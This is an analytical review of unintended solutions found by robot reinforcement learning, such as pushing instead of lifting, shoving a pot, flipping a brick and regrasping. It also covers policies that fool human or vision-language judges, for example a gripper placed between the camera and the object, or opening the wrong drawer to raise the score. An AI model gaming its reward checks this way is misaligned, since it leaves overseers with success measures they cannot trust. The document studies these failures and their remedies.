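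They explain pushcut by saying that a push and a grasp earn the same reward, so the model is free to find either. They add that training gradually eliminates less efficient behaviours. That claim needs more support, because the reward doesn't depend on efficiency. A successful attempt earns 1 whether it takes 90 steps or 190. Pushing may have worked more often than grasping for this model, which completed the task only 28% of the time before reinforcement learning. The training objective could also favour quick methods. As written, it averages over the movements in an attempt, so each movement in a short success gets more weight than one in a long success.

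The published results don't show which of these explanations is correct. Li and colleagues include images of the pushing, but they don't report how often it happened or any experiment that isolates its cause. A second training run with a reward that required the can to leave the table would have been a simple test.

### How much the starting model matters

The researchers did vary the starting model. The version that Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives success rates before and after reinforcement learning for models that had imitated different numbers of demonstrations:

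| Task | No demonstrations | 100 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put can beside pot | 0% → 0% | 9.4% → 51.6% | 28.1% → 61.2% |
| Put object to the left of another | 0% → 0% | 7.8% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 45.3% |
| Put object to the right of another | 0% → 0% | 7.8% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 37.5% |
| Put phone on stand | 0% → 0% | 10.1% → 18.8% | 17.1% → 39.6% |
| Pick up two bottles | 0% → 0% | 1.2% → 4.3% | 29.7% → 68.3% |

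Without demonstrations, the model never succeeded and so never received a reward. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning achieves little if the starting success rate is below about 5%.

Above that level, the starting rate is still a poor guide to how much a task will gain. After 100 demonstrations the can and phone tasks started almost level, but the can task gained 42 points and the phone task 9. Pushing may not explain the difference, even though it gave the can task an easy second method. The left and right tasks also ended in pushing, and their gains after 1,000 demonstrations were the smallest in the table.

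The 5% threshold doesn't seem to hold generally either. In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied their own version of GRPO to the same kind of model and raised success at lifting a pot from 3.1% to 70.3%. On the can task they started from 9.4%, the same as the 100-demonstration model above, and reached 83.6%. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from lifting and how much from pushing.

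### Counting shoves

In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted how often robots used one shortcut in the can task. The robot is told to lift the can and place it beside the pot, but the success test checks only where the two objects end up. A robot can therefore succeed by leaving the can where it is and pushing the pot over to it. They call this a "shove-cheat" and count every successful attempt that moved the pot by at least 10 cm.

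The researchers trained policies with three methods and repeated each training run with five random seeds, so only the random draws during training differed between repeats. They then tested policies from each method 25 times on a physical arm.

| Training method | Shove rate in simulation, lowest to highest seed | Shoves on the physical arm | Clean successes on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|
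| 0-or-1 reward only | 0.7–7.0% | 1 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| RL-ZVP | 0.6–20.0% | 5 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| 0-or-1 reward plus a contact score | 0.6–1.3% | 0 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

The first row describes the *SimpleVLA-RL* recipe. One run pushed the pot ten times as often as another, although the task, reward and settings were identical. An engineer who tests a single trained policy may therefore learn little about what the same recipe will produce in another run.

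RL-ZVP, a method first developed for language models, also learns from groups in which every attempt had the same result, using a measure of how random the policy's choices are. On the can task, it had both the highest plain success rate and the highest shove rate of the three methods, so choosing a policy by success alone would have selected the method most prone to shoving.

The contact score is Deng and colleagues' own addition. They train on

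$$R=\text{success}+0.2\,q$$

where $q$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the robot presses less hard on objects other than the target. Failures then score between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 1 and 1.2, so a gentle failure can never beat a rough success. The score also breaks ties in groups where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, which might have been the real source of the benefit. To check, the researchers replaced $q$ with a random number. On the can task, the random number cut the attempts needed to match the plain reward by 24%, and the real score cut them by 41%. (The measure of success here discounted rough contact.) At that point the real score had improved contact quality by 7 points and the random number by 1. This is decent evidence that the content of the reward changed the behaviour.

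The contact score doesn't show how common pushcut is, however. It doesn't penalize pushing the can, because the can is the target, so an attempt that slid the can up to the pot would count as clean. The two groups would probably also judge such an attempt differently. Li and colleagues call pushing a more efficient solution, while Deng and colleagues read the instruction as asking for a lift, which pushing skips.

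### Turning a box against a wall

In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, Zhou and Held (2022) trained a small network from scratch, without demonstrations. Extrinsic dexterity means using the surroundings, such as a table or a wall, to do what a simple hand cannot do alone.

In one simulation, a 15 by 20 by 5 cm box lies flat in a bin. A two-finger gripper cannot grasp the box from above, only from the side with one finger over it and one under it, but the floor blocks the lower finger. The policy receives the positions of the box, the gripper and the desired grasp, and chooses a small movement twice a second for 20 seconds. An attempt succeeds if the gripper ends within 3 cm and 10 degrees of the desired grasp.

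The trained policy typically touches the side of the box with the gripper's upper finger and pushes the box against the wall, rotating it upwards. The finger mostly sticks or rolls on the surface and sometimes slides. Once the lower fingertip is underneath, the gripper lets the box drop onto that fingertip, then adjusts its position until the fingers are ready to close. Sometimes the policy instead stands the box on its side and grasps it in that position. The same policy can use either method, depending on how the box is lying.

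The reward was a process reward. With the minus signs written out, it amounts to

$$r=-\left(50\,\Delta T+2\,\Delta\theta+200\sum_{i=1}^{6}d_i\right)$$

where $\Delta T$ and $\Delta\theta$ are the distance and angle between the gripper and the desired grasp, and $d_i$ is how far each of six points on the gripper, if it were already in the desired grasp, would be below the table top. Walls and rotation appear nowhere in it. But the last term shrinks only when the box tilts or rises, so the reward did ask the robot to uncover the grasp somehow.

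Zhou and Held put the box in a bin so that the robot could use the walls, and they cite earlier robots that turned objects against a wall, so the use of the wall was largely foreseeable, although they call it emergent. The choice of finger was harder to predict. During training, some policies tried to scoop the box up with the *lower* finger and roll that finger underneath, as one might expect, but they usually got stuck. Scooping reduces the penalty because it lifts the box, but this gripper's fingers cannot move in the way needed to finish the grasp.

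The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time, with five seeds for each version:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 100% success within 4,000 attempts |
| No walls | 0% success; the policies pushed the box off the table |
| No penalty for a blocked grasp | Lower success; policies got stuck more often |
| Reward of only 0 or −1 | Much slower learning |
| Stiffer control of the gripper | Lower success |
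| Direct control of joint positions or torques | Worse performance |

The first two rows show that the method depended on the wall, whereas no one has yet established the cause of pushcut. Comparing versions this way is the main strength of simulation. At 20 seconds per attempt, one run of 4,000 attempts would take a physical arm 22 hours of continuous motion, and someone would have to put the box back after each attempt. Running all seven versions with five seeds each would take about a month.

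Raising the weight on distance from 50 to 70 reduced performance by 50%, while most other adjustments to the weights made little difference. Moving the desired grasp changed the policy's method. For a grasp near a corner of the box, the policy pushed on the side to flip the box, and for a grasp on another side, it used a different wall.

Zhou and Held ran the policies on a physical arm without further training, ten times for each of ten test cases. A policy trained on one fixed simulated box succeeded in 33% of attempts. A second policy, trained on a range of box sizes, weights and friction that the computer gradually widened, succeeded in 78%. Both succeeded in 9 out of 10 attempts with the standard cardboard box. With a box covered in tape, which tended to stick to the wall, the first policy succeeded 0 times out of 10 and the second 7. The second policy also succeeded 8 times out of 10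 with a plastic bottle, although both had trained only on boxes.

The better policy's most common failure, in 8 of the 21 classified cases, was a loop in which the robot turned the box up, lowered it and turned it up again. In another 6 cases, the box fell during the rotation.

### Does reinforcement learning invent methods or amplify them?

Li and colleagues present pushcut as a discovery and compare it with the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that began to reconsider its own reasoning during reinforcement learning. The alternative view is that the starting model already showed such behaviour occasionally, and reinforcement learning made it frequent.

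Several findings favour amplification. The model with no successes stayed at zero. *ExToken* (2026) notes that existing methods for training these models typically rely on the policy's own randomness for new experience. Deng and colleagues also found why the robot shoved the pot. It was supposed to use its left arm when the can was to the left of the pot, but in some of these scenes the policy reused the pickup motion it had learned for the right arm and hit the pot on the way. This looked like a new strategy, but it was a familiar movement in the wrong place that sometimes earned a reward.

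Pushcut may have begun in a similar way, with failed grasps that happened to nudge the can into position. One could look for this by running the starting model many times and counting pushes, but Li and colleagues report no such count. The count would need to cover many attempts, because training used 512 attempts per update (64 scenes with eight attempts each), so even rare pushes could occur regularly. If 1,000 attempts by the starting model contained no push, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is enough for one or two pushes per update. The pretraining data also included large mixed collections of robot recordings, some of which may well contain pushing.

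The wall experiment shows that amplification cannot explain every unexpected solution, because Zhou and Held's network started untrained and had no competent strategy to amplify. Its process reward let the policy learn the manoeuvre piece by piece. With a reward of 0 or 1, the first complete success has to come by luck or from the starting model. Even then, the policy changes with each update, so a sequence that was practically impossible at the start may become reachable halfway through training. There is evidence that pushcut was absent from the demonstrations, but none that it was absent from the starting model.

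*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning improves only the choice of actions in vision-language models that play simple games and navigate, or also their understanding of images. Success in one game, EzPoints, rose from 1.6% to 81.3%, another large gain from a start below 5%. The models also got better at answering questions about what they saw, but according to the paper's title, they had learned where to look, not how to perceive. This fits the amplification view, though results from games are only limited evidence about robot arms.

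Reinforcement learning can also remove a method that a model has already learned. Zang and colleagues trained a model to close a drawer, and it copied its human operators' habit of rotating the gripper before pushing. After reinforcement learning in simulation, the model pushed directly. On a physical robot, each version succeeded in 8 out of 10 attempts, so the success rate did not reveal the change in method.

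### Contact and damage

Simulators are least reliable about what happens when things touch. Deng and colleagues found that a hard knock could send the simulated pot unrealistically far, whereas the same knock moved a real pot much less. Many shoves that counted as successes in simulation therefore failed on the physical arm. The habit itself carried over, since the RL-ZVP policy still shoved the pot in 5 of 25 trials. (With 2 to 6 clean successes per method, those trials are too few to rank the methods by success.)

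The simulator's default settings sometimes produced unrealistic contacts, so Zhou and Held had to halve its time step and adjust how it modeled sliding. The physical arm also moved less than the simulated one for the same command, so they used slightly larger movements and one decision per second instead of two.

Damage is harder to correct for, because it appears in a simulation only if someone has modelled it. In the simulated comparison, stiffer control of the gripper slowed learning and lowered success modestly. When Zhou and Held tried it on the physical robot, the arm deformed the object and the surface of the bin.

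Pushcut has not been tested on a physical arm. Li and colleagues did run simulation-trained models on physical arms, where reinforcement learning raised average success from 17.5% to 38.5%, but the four tasks involved bowls, a cup, a bottle and a bell. Their results don't show whether the push would work with real friction or whether a full, open can would stay upright.

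## Regrasping, tipping and blowing air on physical robots

Google's 2018 grasping policy trained only on physical robots, so its habits can't have come from errors in how a simulator models contact. The bottle it knocked over was a real ketchup bottle. Seven arms gathered the training data over about 800 robot hours, with the reward of 1 for a lift and the penalty of 0.05 per step described earlier.

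### How the policy picks a movement

Kalashnikov and colleagues trained a network to score movements rather than to output them. The network takes in what the robot senses and one candidate movement. It then estimates how much reward the robot will collect if it makes that movement now and the best available ones afterwards. This estimate is the value function, usually written $Q$. Training moves each estimate towards

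$$r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward for the movement, $s'$ the situation it leads to, $a'$ any movement the robot could make next, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, here 0.9. Such estimates tend to be too optimistic, so the researchers computed the second term with two older copies of the network and used the lower result. That precaution alone raised success on the physical robots from 63% to 81% in one comparison.

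The formula passes credit backwards from a lift to the movements that prepared it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that closing the gripper on an upright bottle scores 0.5, and that a bottle lying on its side would allow a movement that scores 0.8. A nudge that topples the bottle is then worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.67, so the robot nudges the bottle rather than closing the gripper. If toppling takes two movements, the first is worth 0.55, which is still more than 0.5. If it takes three, the first is worth only 0.45, so the robot closes the gripper instead.

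To choose a movement, the software draws 64 candidates at random and scores them. It keeps the best 6, fits a bell curve to them, then draws and scores 64 more from that curve. The robot makes the best movement found, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. An engineer can therefore check the score of any single next movement, but can't read in advance that the robot will tip an object first and grasp it later, because the system stores no such plan.

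### Success on new objects

In the main test, each of the seven robots made 102 attempts on objects that had not appeared in training. The policy succeeded in 96% of them, compared with 78% for Google's earlier method, which aimed only for success on the next grasp and couldn't control when the gripper opened or closed. Part of the gap came from extra practice, since a policy trained only on the stored recordings reached 87%, and a further 28,000 attempts, made while training continued, brought it to 96%. The earlier method reached 67% when trained on the usable part of the same recordings.

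The robots dropped each object back into the bin, so a policy could have scored well by lifting the easiest one over and over. Kalashnikov and colleagues did not see this happen, and they also ran a test that ruled it out. One robot had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects, and they repeated this five times. Success was 88% over the first 20 attempts and 76% over all 30, compared with 72% in both cases for the earlier method. The last objects were mostly small, and some were stuck in corners the robot couldn't reach.

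### What the robots did on the way to a lift

The policy also adapted when a grasp went wrong. The robot moved the gripper and took a firmer hold when an object began to slip, and it followed a ball that rolled out of the fingers. According to Irpan and Pastor, in clutter the policy tried one object after another until the fingers held something firmly. In dense clutter, this could turn into the repeated regrasping described earlier.

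The main evidence for these behaviours is eight illustrated grasps and some videos. They show that the policy could tip a bottle, but not how often it did.

Kalashnikov and colleagues reported counts for two of the behaviours. They gave the robot the block puzzle 24 times, reassembling it after every grasp, and the policy lifted a block 19 times, compared with 13 for the earlier method. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two methods were equally good, so it is weak evidence that the policy is better. The gripper couldn't take hold of a block without first separating it from the others, so the earlier method, which never planned a push, must have loosened the blocks in its 13 successes, presumably by bumping them during a grasp.

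In the other test, a researcher pushed a tennis ball away the first time it was between the robot's fingers, so the robot could succeed only by responding to the ball's new position. The policy succeeded in 28 of 38 attempts and the earlier method in 4 of 25. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, although the earlier method's lack of control over the gripper probably explains some of it. In both tests, the researchers counted lifts as an indirect measure of how often and how well the policy prepared its grasps.

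### Discounts and step costs on physical arms

The earlier tipping example suggested that pressure to be quick can change which method is best. Kalashnikov and colleagues varied the same two settings as in that example. The policies in their physical tests received only the camera image, while the policies in the simulated tests below also received the gripper's state and height.

| Discount factor | Cost per step | Success, physical robots | Success in simulation, early | Success in simulation, late |
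|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | 53% | 68% | 92% |
| 0.7 | None | 28% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 63% | 75% | 95% |

The drop from 53% to 28% could mean that the robots lost slow but reliable methods such as pushing first, or mainly that they learned more slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lift on the tenth movement is worth 0.39 at the start, but with 0.7 it is worth only 0.04. The simulated results suggest that the heavier discount slowed learning, perhaps because such small values are hard to tell apart. In simulation, it lowered performance a lot after 300,000 training updates but hardly at all after a million. The physical policies trained for 2.5 million updates, but on a fixed set of recordings and with less information. None of these tests recorded how often the robots pushed, tipped or regrasped, so they can't show which explanation is right.

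Another design choice, how an attempt ended, is more directly relevant to regrasping. In some versions, a written rule ended the attempt once the closed gripper had passed a set height and was still rising. In others, the policy decided when to stop, so it could keep adjusting its hold. Policies trained on recordings succeeded 87% of the time when they decided when to stop and 81% of the time with the written rule. After further practice, the rates were 96% and 95%.

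### Pushing from a list of two actions

In *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zeng, Song and colleagues gave their robot much less freedom. It could either push 10 cm in a straight line with the tip of its closed gripper, in any of 16 directions, or grasp from directly above, at any of 16 angles. One network scored pushes and another scored grasps at every point of the camera image, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring of the 1.6 million options.

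Here the designers had programmed the pushing, and the robot learned when and where to use it. Learning therefore took far less robot time, about 5.5 hours on one arm, though for a narrower range of objects, mostly toy blocks. In seven difficult arrangements, such as blocks packed side by side, the robot cleared the table 71.4% of the time, compared with 42.9% for a version that could only grasp. Its grasps succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the grasp-only version.

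The robot received a reward of 1 for a grasp and 0.5 for any push that visibly changed the scene. To test whether the bonus for pushes explained the pushing, Zeng and colleagues removed it in simulation. With a reward only for grasps, the robot still learned to push in ways that helped the next grasp, but more slowly. Its grasps eventually succeeded 70–80% of the time.

A simpler version without that prospect chose whichever action seemed most likely to work immediately, and a push counted as having worked if anything moved. In simulated clutter, it kept pushing objects until they left the workspace. It cleared only 54.5% of the tables, compared with 90.9% for the version that couldn't push.

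A fixed list of actions makes a robot's methods easier to count, because each push is logged separately. Zeng and colleagues could therefore report how often a push led straight to a successful grasp, which Google's team could have learned only by watching the arm. The list also rules out some methods, so although a push might knock a bottle over, the robot had no separate toppling movement to learn. Even so, Zeng and colleagues write that some interactions went "beyond our expectations", including pushes that moved several blocks together or broke up a cluster through a chain of collisions. An engineer who knew that every push would be straight and 10 cm long still wouldn't have known where the blocks would end up.

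### Opening a bag with air

In *DextAIRity*, Xu, Chi and colleagues (2022) used blown air to open a closed bag. Two arms held the bag by its rim while a third pointed a $20 air pump at it. The policy received a depth image from above and chose the pump's position and its upward or downward angle, with up to four blows per attempt. The reward was 1 if the bag's visible area from the side passed a set threshold, and 0 otherwise.

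The team trained this policy on physical robots because their simulation of air was too crude for bags. The robots collected 4,400 examples in 10 hours by trying random blows with one white cotton bag. The policy opened three other bags 98%, 94% and 84% of the time. A fixed blow towards the centre of the workspace opened the same bags 40%, 52% and 56% of the time, and shaking never opened them.

The designers chose blowing as an action, but the robot learned how to aim. The policy tended to blow horizontally first and from a steeper angle afterwards. Xu and colleagues explain that the horizontal blow covers more space and shows how the bag reacts, which allows a better-aimed second blow. This explanation may overstate what the policy learned. The network was trained to predict whether a particular blow would leave the bag open, and nothing in its training rewarded gathering information. Perhaps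 a horizontal blow was the most likely to open a bag that hung closed, and a steeper one was the most likely to work after the first blow had failed.

The two accounts lead to different predictions when a steep blow is more likely to work at once. If the first blow were a test of the bag, the robot would probably still make it. On the simpler account, the robot would start with the steep blow. Neither account helps when two layers of fabric stick together, because then no angle lets the air in.

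The same study included a policy trained in simulation to spread out crumpled rectangles of cloth. It aimed air at the parts that were still folded, and did the same with real shirts and dresses. The researchers found this behaviour intuitive, but they had not expected it to carry over so well to clothes.

### Arms that go back for the box

In *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025), Johnson, Alessi and colleagues studied regrasping with a much larger robot called Baloo, a torso with two soft, air-filled arms that hug a box and lift it. Its policy was trained in simulation and ran on the physical robot without further training. The robot lifted five kinds of cardboard box, weighing from 1 to 9.8 kg, in 22 of 25 trials.

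The policy received a reward of 10 for raising the box by half a metre, −2 for tipping it over, and up to 0.1 per step for staying close to a guiding motion that the researchers had written by hand. In that motion, the robot lowers its torso with its arms spread, closes its arms and raises its torso, without a second try.

When a researcher knocked a box out of the robot's arms and pushed it further away, the robot opened its arms, approached the box again and lifted it. Neither the reward nor the guiding motion specified this recovery. If anything, the guiding motion encouraged the robot to stay put, because the robot could have kept earning up to 0.1 per step by holding the motion's final pose after a slip.

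Johnson and colleagues suggest that the policy may infer a slip from the measured position of the box, but a simpler explanation may be enough. The policy receives the current positions and speeds of the box and the robot, but it has no clock and no record of earlier attempts. Its inputs just after the box falls on the floor are much like those at the start of a new attempt, so it does what it learned to do at the start. Google's policy also used only information from the present moment. If this explanation is right, a designer can expect some regrasping from almost any closed-loop policy that has no memory and has learned to start from many positions.

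A robot that fails and ends up back in the same situation will tend to fail the same way again, so loops can be expected. With a tall box only 20 cm wide, Baloo's arms jammed against each other because the team had fitted a protective cover to one arm after training. The robot dropped the box, tried again and jammed again, until the box happened to land where the arms could close. Training cannot have reinforced dropping as a cure for the jam, because the simulation contained no cover, even though the behaviour looks like that of the invented robot that drops a metal part until it lies well. Something similar might explain why Google's arms repeatedly regrasped objects in clutter, and why Zhou and Held's physical arm got stuck in a loop of turning a box up and lowering it again. Zeng and colleagues foresaw the problem and let their networks keep learning slightly during tests, so that an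 action that achieved nothing would lose its high score.

Johnson and colleagues also tried a more conventional process reward, with points for getting close to the box, touching it and lifting it. In simulation, this reward kept rising throughout training, but success peaked early. The arms often closed too soon and tipped the box over.

### How often robots regrasp

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, measured regrasping on a physical arm. They trained policies in simulation with the same general reward for every task. The reward covered completing the task, moving the object towards its goal, keeping the gripper near the object, and moving smoothly and safely. Each training attempt began in a randomly chosen situation, such as with the gripper far from the object, already holding it, or close to the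 goal.

The reported results include the usual success rate and how often the robot succeeded on the first try, without dropping the object and grasping it again. The percentages correspond to 41, 55 and 52 trials.

| Task on the physical robot | Success | Success at the first try | Successes that came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a hole | 85.4% | 22.0% | 26 of 35 |
| Screw in a table leg | 56.4% | 43.6% | 7 of 31 |
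| Put a drawer in a cabinet | 15.4% | 5.8% | 5 of 8 |

Three-quarters of the successes with the peg came after a failed first try. Dropping a peg on a table does no harm, but a laboratory that hoped to use the same policy for glass tubes would care more about the 22%. A policy that imitated 100 human demonstrations succeeded about 2% of the time on each task, so the regrasping policy was much better for objects that can be dropped without damage.

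In simulation, Yin and colleagues also saw the robot use methods that their reward did not specify. It pressed the table leg against the table to get a better grip. It repeatedly flipped the drawer over and then pushed it into the cabinet, without settling on a firm grasp, although many of its training attempts had started with one. The camera-based version of the drawer policy succeeded 84% of the time in simulation and 15% on the physical arm, whereas the peg policy did better on the physical arm than in simulation.

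The objects used for testing affect the count too. Xu, Sun and Zou (2026), in *Dr. Grasp-RL*, trained a five-fingered hand with a reward based only on how high the object rose, and counted separate grasp attempts in simulation. With familiar objects, about 10% of the successes of the version meant for physical use came after the first attempt. With unfamiliar objects the share was 19%. For three earlier learned policies, it was never above 0.8% with the hand mounted on an arm. So a team that tests on its training objects may see about half as many retries as its customers will. (For the physical hand, *Dr. Grasp-RL* shows sequences in which it retries, without a count.)

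### What else moves

Counts of side effects are harder to find than counts of regrasps, but Johnson and colleagues provide one from simulation. They pressed down on 1,000 boxes with 100 newtons, one second on and one second off, and compared the learned policy with the guiding motion alone.

| Outcome for 1,000 boxes | Guiding motion | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted | 822 | 850 |
| Slipped | 112 | 50 |
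| Tipped over | 66 | 100 |

The learned policy lifted more boxes than the guiding motion but also tipped more over. Of the boxes it tipped, 48 had only slipped under the guiding motion, and in those cases the policy tended to overcorrect for a slip. Its training reward penalised tipping and had no such penalty for slipping, so the designers clearly preferred a slip to a tip, but training had not included these disturbances. On the physical robot, no box tipped in 25 trials. This is weak evidence, because the simulated tipping rate without any disturbance was 2.5%, which would produce fewer than one tip in 25 trials.

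A robot sometimes has to move other objects to reach its target. *ClutterDexGrasp* (2025) describes a policy, trained in simulation and moved to a physical robot, that reaches a buried object by gently nudging aside whatever lies on top. The policy has no written rule for when to stop clearing and start grasping. Counting every neighbouring object that moves would be pointless for a robot like this. A useful test would limit how far and how hard the robot may push them.

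## Case reports of solutions that satisfied the reward but not the designer

Some of the best-known unexpected solutions in robotics come from case reports, which may be half a sentence in a paper, a short video, or an anecdote collected later. These reports rarely include counts, and retellings sometimes change the details, so it helps to check the original report. The cases involve four different faults, each needing a different repair.

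| Fault | What went wrong | What needs changing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | The reward measured what someone wrote down, which was not what the designer wanted | The reward |
| Fooled judge | A person or a network scored the attempt and got it wrong | The judge, or what the judge can see |
| Simulator error | The method works only in the simulator | The simulator |
| Overlooked method | The method really does the task, but the designer had not thought of it | Perhaps nothing |

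### The flipped brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stacked the bricks. The researchers therefore rewarded the intermediate stages too. At each step, the reward was 0.125 for having the fingers around the brick, 0.25 for a grasp and 1 for a stack. The program counted a grasp whenever the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that only a held brick could be that high.

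At some stage of development, the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to get the grasping reward by turning the brick over. The chosen point did reach the required height, so the error was in the reward. Popov and colleagues mention the flip in half a sentence and show it in a video, but don't say how many training runs ended that way.

The more familiar version comes from a DeepMind blog post (2020), which describes a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face. In the comments on *Specification gaming*, a copy of the post, a reader asked why the arm hadn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised that face further. Krakovna replied that the reward was a fixed amount once the bottom face was above 3 cm. The two versions of the reward would lead to different behaviour. If the reward grew with height,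 the best policy would be to hold the brick as high as the arm could reach. With a fixed reward, flipping the brick earns as much as lifting it and is easier.

The same short list contains two other failures. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it never let go of the brick, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Holding the brick earned 0.25 per step, and a finished stack earned 1. If a failed attempt earns no reward, letting go is better than holding on only if it leads to a stack more than about a quarter of the time, which is unlikely for a half-trained arm.

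Popov and colleagues added a bonus for moving the held brick towards the stacking point, and their final policies succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. They also found that the grasping reward was unnecessary when training attempts began at random points along a successful run. The arm then learned the whole task from the reward for a finished stack alone, so the designers did not have to define a successful grasp and risk getting it wrong.

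### The gripper in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system with no written reward. A person watches two short clips of a robot and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues designed the method for non-experts, who give feedback on less than 1% of the robot's experience.

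In one simulated task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on flat video. Training reinforced whatever people preferred in the clips, and a gripper that overlaps the object on screen looks better than one beside it, so the robot could learn this without any notion of deceiving anyone. OpenAI's team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The team doesn't report how many judges were misled or how it noticed the problem.

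A program that checked the object's height would have rejected this grasp, and a person watching the video would have rejected the flipped brick. Using two different kinds of check may therefore catch more than using two of the same kind.

### When a network is the judge

Robotics teams now often use a vision-language model to judge robots' attempts at a task because it can score thousands of them. *RoboReward* (2026), which introduced one such judge, also lists mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The Google model gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to open a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one. It also gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to put the toy.

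*Robometer* (2026) describes a policy trained on such mistakes. Researchers used RoboReward to train the π0 model on a physical arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. Of the 51 attempts that RoboReward classified as successes during training, 45 were failures, often because the robot had handled some other object. The true success rate still rose from 20% to 55%.

In a second task, the robot had to put corn into a pot in the dish rack and then put the lid on. Before training, it tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the full score. After training, it dropped the corn in various parts of the rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With the paper's own judge, also called Robometer, success reached 85% with the bowl and 70% with the corn (in 20 trials each), and the judge gave no false positives in the bowl task.

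But Robometer has a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer to train policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained the policies in simulation, where the software tracked which drawer had moved, then ran them on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Requested drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Requested drawer, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
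|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of the drawer | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's score on corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Someone who followed only the success rate would have seen an improvement in every row. The usual accuracy test also misses the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer, which is little better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise.

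Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula given earlier for reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the starting policy. If the penalty $\beta$ is strong, the share $p(c)$ of attempts with outcome $c$ changes as

$$\frac{d\ln p(c)}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Under the starting policy, opening the requested drawer scored 0.64 on average, opening the wrong one 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. So although the judge scores the right drawer slightly higher, both kinds of opening become more common at nearly the same rate, while attempts in which little happened become less common.

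This gives engineers a test to run before training, in which they let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes and compare the average score for each outcome. In a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy, the starting policy chose a cube by its position, so the scores to compare were those for stacking the decoy and stacking the right cube. Luo and colleagues predicted trouble in one of three arrangements, and training there raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The test was right in all nine comparisons across the two tasks, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

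They fixed this with the corrected images in the table's last row. After each simulated attempt, software puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started and redraws the images. Robometer then scores the new images, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. A simpler rule gave no reward if any other object moved, but it failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

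Errors in judging success can affect imitation learning too. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that teams often use an automatic check to select recordings for training. If the check passes a failed attempt, the policy learns to copy it. In simulation, a program could pick out some of these recordings from the robot's joint readings alone. However, it relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensors would miss.

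### Grasps that exist only in the simulator

According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), policies for many-fingered hands frequently learn grasps that depend on unrealistic simulated friction and then fail on a physical hand. The paper gives no rate for such grasps. It recommends training the hand by having it catch objects, which favours stable grips.

Simulated fingers can also sink into an object and get a hold that no physical hand could have. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) found that researchers almost never measure this penetration in a trained policy's behaviour. One method reports 94.6% grasp success and openly leaves out any measure of penetration. Only one method in the survey reports penetration depth as a result, and it does so for the reference motion the policy should follow, not for the policy's own motion. Published success rates for simulated hands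 may therefore include some impossible grips, and readers can't tell how many.

Learned simulators, or world models, have a different weakness. These networks generate video of what would happen if the robot made certain movements. They learn from recordings, most of which show successes. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark, asked the video generator Wan2.2 to show a humanoid robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the video showed a clean lift. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared outcomes in generated videos with those in a physics simulator. For the baseline models, a line fitted to these results implies that a policy that never succeeded in the simulator would appear to succeed in about 9% of generated videos.

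Training on more failures can help, though the kind of failure seems to matter. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that one released model's values for successes and failures differed by only 0.002. Training on 140 failures from an ordinary policy widened the gap to 0.014, while training on 140 failures made by replaying a successful demonstration and disturbing it partway through widened it to 0.124. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the replaying may not fully explain the larger gap.

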